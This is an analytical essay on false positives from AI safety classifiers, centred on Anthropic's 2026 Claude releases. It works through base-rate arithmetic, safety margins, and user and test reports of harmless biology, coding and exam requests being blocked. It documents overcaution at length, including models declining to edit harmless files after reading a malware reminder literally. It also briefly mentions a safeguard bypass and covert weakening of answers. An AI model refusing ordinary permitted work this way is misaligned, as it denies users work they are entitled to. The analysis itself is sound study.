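Because harmful requests are so rare, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all requests. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would flag 950 of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. To make even half the flags correct on the live service, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000 without missing any more harmful requests.

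Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The other rows in this table are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 of 100 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 95 of 100 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.3 | 99 of 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful requests and adds 600 false alarms for each one caught. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches four more and adds 22,500 false alarms for each.

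Whether that is too many depends on what a miss would cost. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it makes sense when

p × (cost of a missed harmful request) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

A developer who considers a miss 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. At that ratio, even the lowest threshold in the table is justified. I find the ratio plausible for a classifier that guards against biological weapons.

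The formula assumes that every false alarm does equal harm, but a user's fiftieth block in a week probably does more harm than the first.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could flag at most 5% of single requests. It could raise the unguarded model's rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. Because all three limits are averages over mixed subjects, a classifier could meet them and still block a large share of the questions in one science.

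A developer can also accept far more false positives if a flag doesn't block anything. Anthropic runs a monitor called self-assessment, in which Claude rates a conversation for possible harm after it has answered. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives its false-positive rate as 1%. At that rate, the invented service would raise 100,000 false alarms, but none of those users would lose an answer because the monitor only marks conversations for later review.

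### How small rates build up over a session

People who use a model for work send many requests in a row, and so does coding software that calls a model at every step. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a session of 50 requests is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9%.

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, an automated job with 500 such requests has a 39% chance of at least one block. A low error rate per request can therefore interrupt many long jobs, even when the errors aren't concentrated in particular kinds of request.

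However, the errors are not independent. A user's requests in one session tend to concern one subject, and a classifier that misclassifies one question about snake venom will probably misclassify the next. The newer classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues evaluate an answer in the context of the whole conversation, so an alarming phrase near the beginning can affect every later decision. The checks on Anthropic's recent models also cover attached files, so a file that looks dangerous can make the classifier more likely to block any question about it.

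A false-positive rate of 0.1% can affect users very differently depending on how correlated the false alarms are. Suppose the 10 million requests in the invented service come from 200,000 sessions of 50 requests each. If the 10,000 false alarms fall independently, they interrupt about 9,800 sessions, nearly always only once. If they are completely correlated, they block every request in just 200 sessions. A user who meets a single false alarm can reword the question or ask again and carry on, but asking again is useless when the whole session is blocked. If all 200 sessions belong to toxicologists, the refusals are concentrated in one profession.

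Real services lie somewhere between these extremes, and a classifier's error rate can differ greatly from one set of questions to another. The chemical-weapons classifiers tested by Sharma and colleagues flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. They attribute the gap to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult technical material. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, which supports that explanation.

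Exam questions aren't typical chatbot requests, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry requests from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On general traffic, the same classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, about a ninth as much. The filter that selected the chemistry requests didn't check whether they were harmless, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

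Two classifiers that flag the same share of requests on average can wrongly flag different kinds of requests. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe caught about as many attacks as the better classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer who replaced that classifier with the probe would see no change in the WildChat figure, but scientists would be blocked more often.

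### The safety margin

The errors described so far come from what the classifier has failed to learn. A developer that adds a safety margin also knowingly blocks some harmless requests. A request then "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic describes requests as lying on a line from benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so some harmful requests would get through if the boundary sat exactly where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic therefore moves it some way into the benign part, so that most mistakes near the boundary involve harmless requests. This margin also helps against people who try to get around the classifier, since a trick that gets them slightly past the boundary may only unlock benign requests within the margin.

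For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin in cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic went further in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

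The size of the margin depends on how well the classifier separates harmless requests from harmful ones. If harmless questions about fever and harmful questions about pathogens get similar scores, the developer can block the harmful ones only by also blocking many harmless ones. With a better classifier, the developer can narrow the margin without letting more harm through. A more capable model calls for a wider margin, and Anthropic cites Fable 5.1's greater cyber abilities as the reason for its wider margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

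### Four categories of cyber use

Cybersecurity requests need more categories than "safe" and "dangerous" because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts these requests into four.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
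| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until it can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
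| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow, though some requests may still trigger the classifier |

Several of these boundaries separate requests that look nearly identical. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but both requests can contain the same malicious code. An authorised penetration test differs from a break-in mainly in the permission behind it, which a classifier can't verify from the text. Requests to find a certain kind of flaw should also move from high risk to low risk if a rival company releases a model that finds that kind, even though the wording of the requests hasn't changed.

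Classifiers can block even tasks on the benign list. Anthropic writes that its classifiers aren't meant to block these tasks and that any blocks are likely to be false positives from the safety margin. On June 30, 2026, it announced an additional classifier for one technique that had got past the safeguards, and acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This may affect programmers who don't think of their work as security.

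The categories also affect which errors a company counts. Anthropic describes false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. A penetration tester with a signed contract who asks Fable 5 for an exploit is doing legitimate work, but the policy is to block such requests, so the block is neither a false positive in Anthropic's sense nor an over-refusal as defined here. Such blocks could continue even if Anthropic's false-positive rate fell to zero.

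Biology has similar categories. Growing a pathogen is a step in making some vaccines and some weapons, and Anthropic blocks much of this dual-use work on Fable 5 regardless of who asks. Anthropic does want the model to answer a patient's question about a lab result, so any block there is either an error or part of the safety margin.

### Refusal rates that Anthropic has published

Anthropic's researchers have measured several generations of these classifiers on real traffic. All the figures are the company's own.

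| System | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved version of the prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Earlier design, rebuilt (Cunningham and colleagues) | Production traffic | 0.073% refused |
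| Production-grade system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% refused |

Sharma and colleagues set the prototype's thresholds almost entirely to stop attacks, because they used it in a contest where participants selected from 800 applicants tried to break through. The improved version had a longer harmless list, more training data and recalibrated thresholds, and it withstood recorded attacks from the contest better than the prototype did. The comparison somewhat favors the improved version, because no contestants had targeted it directly. Still, the results suggest that most of the prototype's refusals added no protection.

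The 0.38-point increase is less precise than it looks. It corresponds to a difference of 19 conversations out of 5,000, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the paper, describes it as not statistically significant.

The successor system has two stages. A probe screens every exchange, which costs very little because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is

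z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% probability that the text is harmful) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined score is −0.7 (33%). Out of a million requests, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system refuses about 500. The second stage therefore clears roughly 99% of the exchanges it receives. Many false positives from the probe are acceptable because it cannot refuse anything by itself.

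According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its fast first stage screens for high-risk topics, such as biology, while their own first stage screens for attempts to get around the safeguards.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting what users saw. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38 is an increase in refused conversations, each of which can contain many requests, while the 0.05% is a share of individual requests. The original classifiers also covered only chemical weapons.

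A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own version of the earlier design. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower, though these two systems also guarded different models. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. But testers found the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt in the final system, and it needs only 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier design.

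None of these rates applies to the Fable models. The 0.05% rate is for weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, which have a narrow target. The biology classifier on Fable 5 had a much broader target until Anthropic retrained it in August 2026. Anthropic still tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks.

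## What users and testers found blocked in the 2026 releases

Starting in April 2026, Anthropic released models with broader classifiers than Sonnet 4.5's weapons classifiers, and users soon began posting examples of harmless work that the new classifiers had blocked.

Nearly all of this public record concerns Anthropic. Neither OpenAI's account of rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic nor the user's forum post about it includes a count of the harmless requests affected. Nobody appears to have published a launch-week test of an OpenAI or Google model that breaks refusals down by subject, but this lack of data isn't evidence that their models refused less.

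### Claude Opus 4.7 in April

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to Bathgate in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. The week before, it had announced that only selected partners would get Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a weaker model before eventually releasing models in Mythos's class to the public. The safeguards on Opus 4.7 block requests that "indicate prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses". Anthropic had also experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber skills. Penetration testers and others with a legitimate need could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

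That month, Claude Code users filed over 30 complaints about blocks on harmless content on the public issue tracker for the tool, which is Anthropic's coding assistant. The count comes from SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Register. The complaints covered ordinary software development, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. One user reported that Claude would not process prompts in Russian. Other reports described blocked API requests for security work that Anthropic had already approved.

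Helton (2026) describes being blocked by Claude Code in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. He had asked it to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are commands that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments. He got an error about "violative cyber content" and a link to the verification program. Attackers can use hooks to run their own code, which may be why a classifier flagged the request.

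A programmer using Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, reported in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that no request to the model got through. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that the error came from Anthropic, that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6, and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". This is better evidence than a single complaint because Cursor can see many customers' errors, but the reply gives no number.

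Another Cursor user, in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), reported being blocked when changing a flag from true to false and when writing "Hello, world!" The same prompt failed more often as the user repeated it, so its wording can't be the whole cause. The user listed the model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which leaves some doubt about which model was running.

Some blocks had no visible connection to cybersecurity. *Claude Opus 4.7 Chokes, Ignores Memory and Burns Tokens*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, describes a chat in which the blogger sent a prompt about the history of cognitive decline and then uploaded an antislavery cartoon from 1840. The chat paused and offered only to continue with Sonnet, a less capable model. A cyber safeguard had no obvious reason to react to the cartoon, or to Russian. Anthropic was already running classifiers for biological and chemical weapons on other models,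 so the block on structural biology may have come from one of those.

### What the complaint counts can't show

Thirty complaints show that some harmless work was failing and suggest where to look. They aren't enough to calculate a refusal rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests Claude Code handled in April.

The 30 complaints about harmless blocks made up well under 1% of the tracker's entries in April, if entries arrived at anything like the rate they did in May. GitHub, which hosts the tracker, numbers entries in sequence. In a list of recurring faults kept by a user called yurukusa, entry 60366 dates from May 18 and entry 62061 from May 24, so the tracker took in about 1,700 entries in six days. But most people who meet a block probably reword the request or change models without telling anyone.

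A rise in complaints is also weak evidence that the classifiers became stricter. SC Media reports a dramatic increase since October 2025, but a tool that gains users will gain complaints even if its error rate stays the same. yurukusa lists more than 25 further complaints about usage-policy blocks from May 18 to 27, a pace at least as fast as April's. GitHub's software had automatically grouped some of these into three chains of duplicates, so there were fewer separate problems than complaints.

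The counts may also mix refusals from different layers. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (2026) attributes April's refusals to an instruction that Claude Code added to the files it read. The model itself politely reported that it could not continue, whereas Helton got an error from a safeguard. Anthropic warned at release that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than earlier models, which sometimes skipped parts of them. A badly worded instruction that Opus 4.6 ignored might therefore stop Opus 4.7, even if no classifier had changed.

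Finally, some complaints may concern work that Anthropic meant to block, such as penetration testing by people outside the verification program.

### Claude Fable 5 in June

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, advanced AI development, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers), according to *Behold Mythos!*. At launch, Opus 4.8 took over flagged requests in every area except advanced AI development, where Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user.

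Anthropic told users that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but would "trigger, on average, in less than five percent of sessions" (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Anthropic also said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for now, according to gmagazine's summary of the launch post.

Both statements can be true. If biology and chemistry made up 4% of all sessions, every one of those sessions could be blocked without exceeding Anthropic's figure.

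Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals, got no immediate answer, and concluded that the false-positive rate could be above or below 5%. But Anthropic's figure includes every session in which a classifier triggered, rightly or wrongly, so fewer than 5% of sessions can have contained a false alarm. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users for Claude as a whole. If each had one session with Fable 5, 5% would still be 0.9 to 1.5 million sessions.

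It is less clear whose sessions these were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, attributed the figure on launch day to "early data", which must have come largely from people who had the model before its public release. They may have asked about biology more or less often than later users.

Within a day, users were posting examples of ordinary requests that had been blocked. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Other users reported refusals to edit a security architect's résumé and to work on laboratory management software. A disease modeller reported a switch to Opus 4.8 after typing only "hello". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch also triggered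 a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the two conversations may have differed in some other way.

### A test with 120 exam questions

Screenshots show only the questions that somebody chose to post. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a more systematic test, which gave the model a fixed set of questions, including many that should cause no trouble. The page lists no author or date, but the version of Claude Code used suggests the test was run in June.

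The author took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the broad exam set that Anthropic's own researchers had used for an earlier classifier. The subjects fell into three groups:

- Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics have no plausible connection with the safeguards, so any block would be a clear false positive.
- High-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine are ordinary coursework close to the subjects that worry Anthropic.
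- Virology and computer security are subjects that the author expected the classifiers to flag.

Each question ran in its own Claude Code session, so earlier questions could not affect later ones. The prompt asked for only the letter of the right answer. A program then sorted the outcomes into answers and usage-policy errors, so the author did not have to judge them. As a control, the author ran the same questions in the same setup with Opus 4.8, which answered all 120.

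Fable 5 blocked 43, or 36%. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
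| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The ranges are wide because 15 questions are very few. If Fable 5 blocks a share p of all questions like those in high-school biology, the chance that it blocks 15 out of 15 is p^15. Setting this to 2.5% gives

p = 0.025^(1/15) = 0.78,

so a true rate below 78% would rarely produce such a result. The three subjects in the first group can be pooled, since the author expected no blocks in any of them. Solving (1 − p)^45 = 0.025 gives a true rate of at most about 8%. These calculations treat the questions as a random sample, which the first 15 on a list are not.

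Fable 5 blocked 43 of 60 questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none of the 60 in other subjects. The overall rate of 36% means little by itself, because the author chose to draw half the questions from those four subjects.

The sample is too small to support one of the page's main findings, that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. Of the 30 questions in the two subjects, only four got through, all in virology. If four got through at random, they would all fall in one subject or the other about one time in ten. A safer comparison uses all three coursework subjects. Fable 5 blocked 71% of those questions, almost the same as the 73% in virology, so the classifier did not noticeably separate ordinary coursework from a subject closer to dangerous material.

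The blocked questions confirm that it took little to trigger a block. They included questions about natural selection in giraffes, how cells use the energy of electrons, and which senses detect chemicals. In chemistry, Fable 5 blocked a question about how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture, which is standard theory and involves no particular substance.

Computer security was the exception, with no exam questions blocked. The author suggests that the cyber classifier either reacts to code and operations but not to concepts, or makes far fewer mistakes than the biology classifier. Later evidence favours the first explanation, since Fable 5.1 refused most of the GlobeBench tasks about code, nearly always on grounds of cyber harm. Fable 5.1 is a later model with different classifiers, but its refusals show that a model that answers every exam question about security may still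 refuse a programmer's requests.

The control with Opus 4.8 shows that neither the questions nor the test setup would stop every Claude model. The control alone does not establish the author's conclusion that a classifier caused the blocks, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are different models with different safeguards. The form of the refusals is better evidence for a classifier, since Claude Code returned a hard error citing the usage policy instead of a reply in which Fable 5 declined to answer. In a chat, falling back to Opus 4.8 would have spared the user most of the disruption, because it could answer all of these questions. An automated job has no such protection if fallback is off. The author warns that when one program directs several copies of the model, a single such error can halt the whole job.

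An anonymous author ran the test once, and nobody can repeat it on the same system because Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier. The author also warns that Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time without changing the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises the same difficulty for scoring Fable 5 on public tests. Scores can go out of date overnight if the classifiers are on, and testing without them means scoring a model that the public can't use.

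The result is still credible, mainly because Anthropic later confirmed the pattern. The author calls the blocks a "mis-fire", but Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had blocked biology deliberately, so blocking all 15 high-school biology questions was roughly what the company had chosen to do. It is more surprising that nearly half of the medicine questions got through.

### Fable 5's return in July

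Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government applied export controls to it on June 12. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, it wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

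By the time access returned on July 1, Anthropic had added the classifier mentioned earlier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but Anthropic gave no rate for these extra false alarms.

The new classifier may add little protection. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same attack demonstration. If those results are right, programmers now get more false alarms so that Fable 5 will withhold something they can get from other models. However, Anthropic had an interest in describing the bypass as minor, because the government had used it as grounds for taking the company's best models off the market. The classifier may also stop more dangerous variants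 of the technique.

Users complained again as soon as the model returned, but mostly about a different problem. NDTV Profit (2026) collected screenshots in which Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. In another case, a user asked about mitochondria and received a basic answer with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message, which is consistent with a fallback to Opus 4.8. Some users claimed that Anthropic had intentionally weakened the model on its return.

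The biology blocks are poor evidence for that claim. The classifier added for the July return targeted a cyber technique, while the broad block on biology dated from June 9. Unutmaz, who posted the question about cancer research, wrote that the model was "as useless as before". These complaints show that the June setting was still in place, but they don't help measure what changed for programmers. The clearest evidence of that change is still Anthropic's own admission.

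### The dispute over blocking biology at launch

Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that it avoided a delay of weeks or months. It also argues that harmful and useful biology are hard to tell apart. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm could present a dangerous task as this kind of research. According to the company's own assessments, Fable 5 could give such a person abilities they could not find elsewhere.

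The estimate of the delay seems fair, since Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier on August 7, just over eight weeks after launch. The suspension lasted almost three of those weeks, although work on the classifier could presumably have continued.

Biologists answer that the safeguards blocked work with no conceivable link to weapons. Unutmaz's list of open questions in cancer research is a good example, since any review article contains such a list. Security researchers had made similar complaints about earlier models, and Helton's question about git hooks is a similar case. Claburn also quotes someone with a commercial interest, the founder of a service that removes safeguards from models, who doubts that people will put up with such refusals in the long term.

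Some of the criticism came from inside Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could tune them over time (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised that same week, but in the statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised for hiding a separate safeguard against AI research and did not call the biology block a mistake.

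The risk Anthropic describes justifies blocking requests whose answers could help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't directly justify blocking the giraffe question, because the answer is in school textbooks and Opus 4.8 would give it anyway. Anthropic blocked such questions because it did not yet trust its classifier to separate them from dangerous ones. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a company should release a model before its classifier can tell the two apart.

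For most biologists, the early release was probably no worse than a delay. Either way, they would have had to use Opus 4.8 for biology until August, and with the early release they could at least use Fable 5 for other things in June. People whom a delay would have spared have a stronger complaint. They include programmers whose automated jobs, built on Fable 5, failed on a stray biological term, and people outside biology whose work happened to look like it, such as the user with the laboratory software. Nobody has published a count of either group.

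Anthropic could have reduced the frustration by describing the block more consistently. It reportedly wrote in its launch post that most biology requests would fall back. But on the same day Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan only that "there might be some benign requests that end up being blocked initially". A biology teacher who read that interview would have expected occasional blocks, and could reasonably have reported a block on every question as a bug.

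## Refusals caused by text the user did not write

Mike Famulare, the disease modeller who was switched from Fable 5 after typing "hello", is a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He filed issue 66657 on Claude Code's public tracker on June 9, 2026, the day of the release. In the passage Claburn quotes, Famulare writes that a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account. In one of those sessions, his only input was "hello!", and Claude Code had not yet read a file or used a tool.

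### The "hello" case

A greeting contains nothing for a biology classifier to flag, so other text in the request must have caused the refusal. Along with the user's message, Claude Code sends the system prompt, tool descriptions, and the names of any servers the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside data and software.

*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (hyrax.dev, 2026) reports that the block recurred in six sessions in a row and that Famulare concluded the classifier was scoring this fixed material. One of his servers was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections", after a dataset on the death and illness each disease causes. A classifier that blocked almost all biology could easily have reacted to that name.

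The evidence doesn't establish that the name was the cause, though. hyrax.dev, the blog of a company that sells automated code review, mentions no test in which Famulare disconnected the server and tried again. Another user reported a switch after typing "hi", and several people reproduced it, according to *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026). If some of them had no biology-related tools, Claude Code's standard text may have come close to triggering the classifier by itself.

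The anonymous test with 120 exam questions also ran in Claude Code, but none of its questions outside biology, chemistry and medicine were blocked. The standard text was therefore not enough to cause a block in that test. Something specific to Famulare's setup is the more likely cause, and the server names are a good candidate.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the issue, so this explanation remains Famulare's inference. A spokesperson did tell Claburn that the company had made its safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives in biological research.

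Anthropic confirms in *Model configuration*, a guide to Claude Code, that a session's first request can cause a fallback because it carries material from the user's workspace. A repository (a project's shared store of code) with biology or security content can be enough. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* repeated this warning on June 11, so Anthropic had published it within two days of the release.

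To check for this, Anthropic recommends a safe mode that leaves out custom instructions, MCP servers and other additions. This suggests that the servers can affect the classifier, and Anthropic's help page on the Fable models also lists content from connected services among the things the checks read. Even in safe mode, Claude Code sends directory names and the status of the user's recent changes, so a folder called "anthrax_model" could still trigger a refusal.

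### Why a pocket can follow a person or a workplace

Suppose a classifier scores each part of a request, adds up the scores, and blocks the request if the total is above 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability of harm. An epidemiologist and an accountant ask the same question about fever medicine, but only the epidemiologist has connected a disease database.

| Part of the request | Accountant | Epidemiologist |
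|---|---|---|
| Standard text | −3 | −3 |
| Name of the database | none | +2 |
| Question about fever medicine | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Total | −1.8 (14%) | +0.2 (55%) |
| Result | Answered | Blocked |

If the epidemiologist types "hello", which adds nothing, her total is −1 and she gets an answer. But if her project notes add another 1.5, the total for "hello" rises to 0.5, and the system blocks every session she starts. Real classifiers score the text as a whole rather than adding up separate scores, so harmless additions can still get an ordinary question blocked.

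Much of the added text stays the same from day to day. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md and up to 200 lines of notes it saved from earlier work, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It also has access to the recent history of changes to the code. It resends the instruction file with every message, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

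A team that shares a repository usually shares its instruction file too. If that file describes a virology laboratory, everyone on the team may have requests blocked, including a programmer who only changes page layouts. Saved notes can cause the same problem for a single user. The blocks may stop when that person opens another project, even if they ask the same questions.

An application's system prompt can also cause refusals for all its users. If it tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field or write in a scratchpad before answering, any request can trigger Anthropic's block on copying out internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the application's maker has to change the instruction.

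An engineer who sorted blocked requests by what the user had typed would classify Famulare's as a greeting. Repeated blocks can also look like a penalty on the account. Anthropic tells people who work in biology or offensive security that frequent fallbacks are "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag".

Anthropic has retrained the biology classifier since June and now lists biology among the categories in which it measures few false positives, so Famulare's setup might work today. But Anthropic still warns that the first request can trigger a fallback, and that biology-related code often does.

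### Why a block persists

An application normally sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a passage that a classifier flags in the third message is sent again with the tenth. Anthropic therefore warns that switching back to Fable 5 may cause another fallback while the original request remains in the conversation, and suggests editing the earlier message before trying again. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives developers the same reason not to resend a refused request to the same model.

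Editing a message may not help if the flagged passage came from a search result or a file. Starting a new conversation removes the passage unless the application adds the same text to every conversation, which would explain why starting over did not help Famulare.

The API routes the conversation to the fallback model for an hour because of the same problem. Anthropic expects the first model to decline again on every turn and doesn't want the customer to pay for those attempts. It stores the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far. Editing the flagged passage would change the hash, so the edited conversation should go to the first model again.

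Retrying can also cost money. In June, Bricken and colleagues told customers they would not be charged for a request that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. Under Anthropic's rules as of September, customers do pay for biology requests blocked this way, so a customer who resends a long conversation five times pays for its text five times.

When a biology request is flagged in Claude Code, the session falls back from a stronger model to Opus 5 and stays there. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers but no fallback model for biology, so if they flag a later request, the user gets a refusal.

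### What one blocked sub-agent does to a longer task

Programmers often divide a large job among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own instructions and part of the work. A main agent starts them and collects their results. A classifier can block one sub-agent while the rest continue. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the blocked sub-agent moves to the fallback model.

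Suppose a hospital asks Fable 5.1 to review its software, and the main agent gives one module to each of ten sub-agents. One sub-agent reads the laboratory module, which contains many pathogen names, and a classifier flags its request. By default, Claude Code reruns the request on Opus 5, a less capable model. The job finishes, but the final report may not mention the switch.

If the user has told Claude Code to ask before switching models, however, the sub-agent fails, because Claude Code does not ask on a sub-agent's behalf. The main agent receives the error and might then review the unfinished module itself, start another sub-agent or leave the module out. A sub-agent also fails when its category has no fallback model, as with biology on Sonnet 5.5.

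With the same setting, a block on the main agent is more serious. If Claude Code is running from a script and cannot show the question to anyone, the turn ends with a refusal. An overnight job could stop there until somebody looks at it.

Developers who build their own systems on the API have more ways to mishandle a refusal. A fallback setting on the main request does not apply to model calls that a tool makes, and a single turn can produce several refusals, so Anthropic advises developers to set up fallback and retries for each request. The API returns a classifier refusal as a successful reply, sometimes an empty one, so a carelessly written program could record the laboratory module as reviewed, with no problems found. A block partway through an answer can also cut off an instruction to a tool, leaving text the next program cannot parse.

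Work split between models is also a problem for companies that have approved only one model for certain tasks. hyrax.dev points out that a log may list Fable 5 for a session in which Opus did part of the work. The API's usage data record every attempt, so a developer whose system saves those data can find out which model answered.

Sub-agents can also fail together. If all ten receive the same project notes and those notes trigger the classifier, a replacement given the same notes will probably fail too. No one has published a count of how often either kind of failure happens.

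### When an added instruction makes the model decline

Added text can cause refusals even if no classifier reacts to it. Rentier Digital blames Opus 4.7's refusals in April on a reminder about malware that Claude Code attached to the files it read. The reminder was presumably meant to stop the model from improving malicious programs. However, in one issue on the tracker, a user reported that the model had split it into two separate rules: check whether the file is malware, and do not modify any code. The wording did not make clear that the second rule applied only to malware, so a model that followed it literally could find a file harmless and still decline to edit it.

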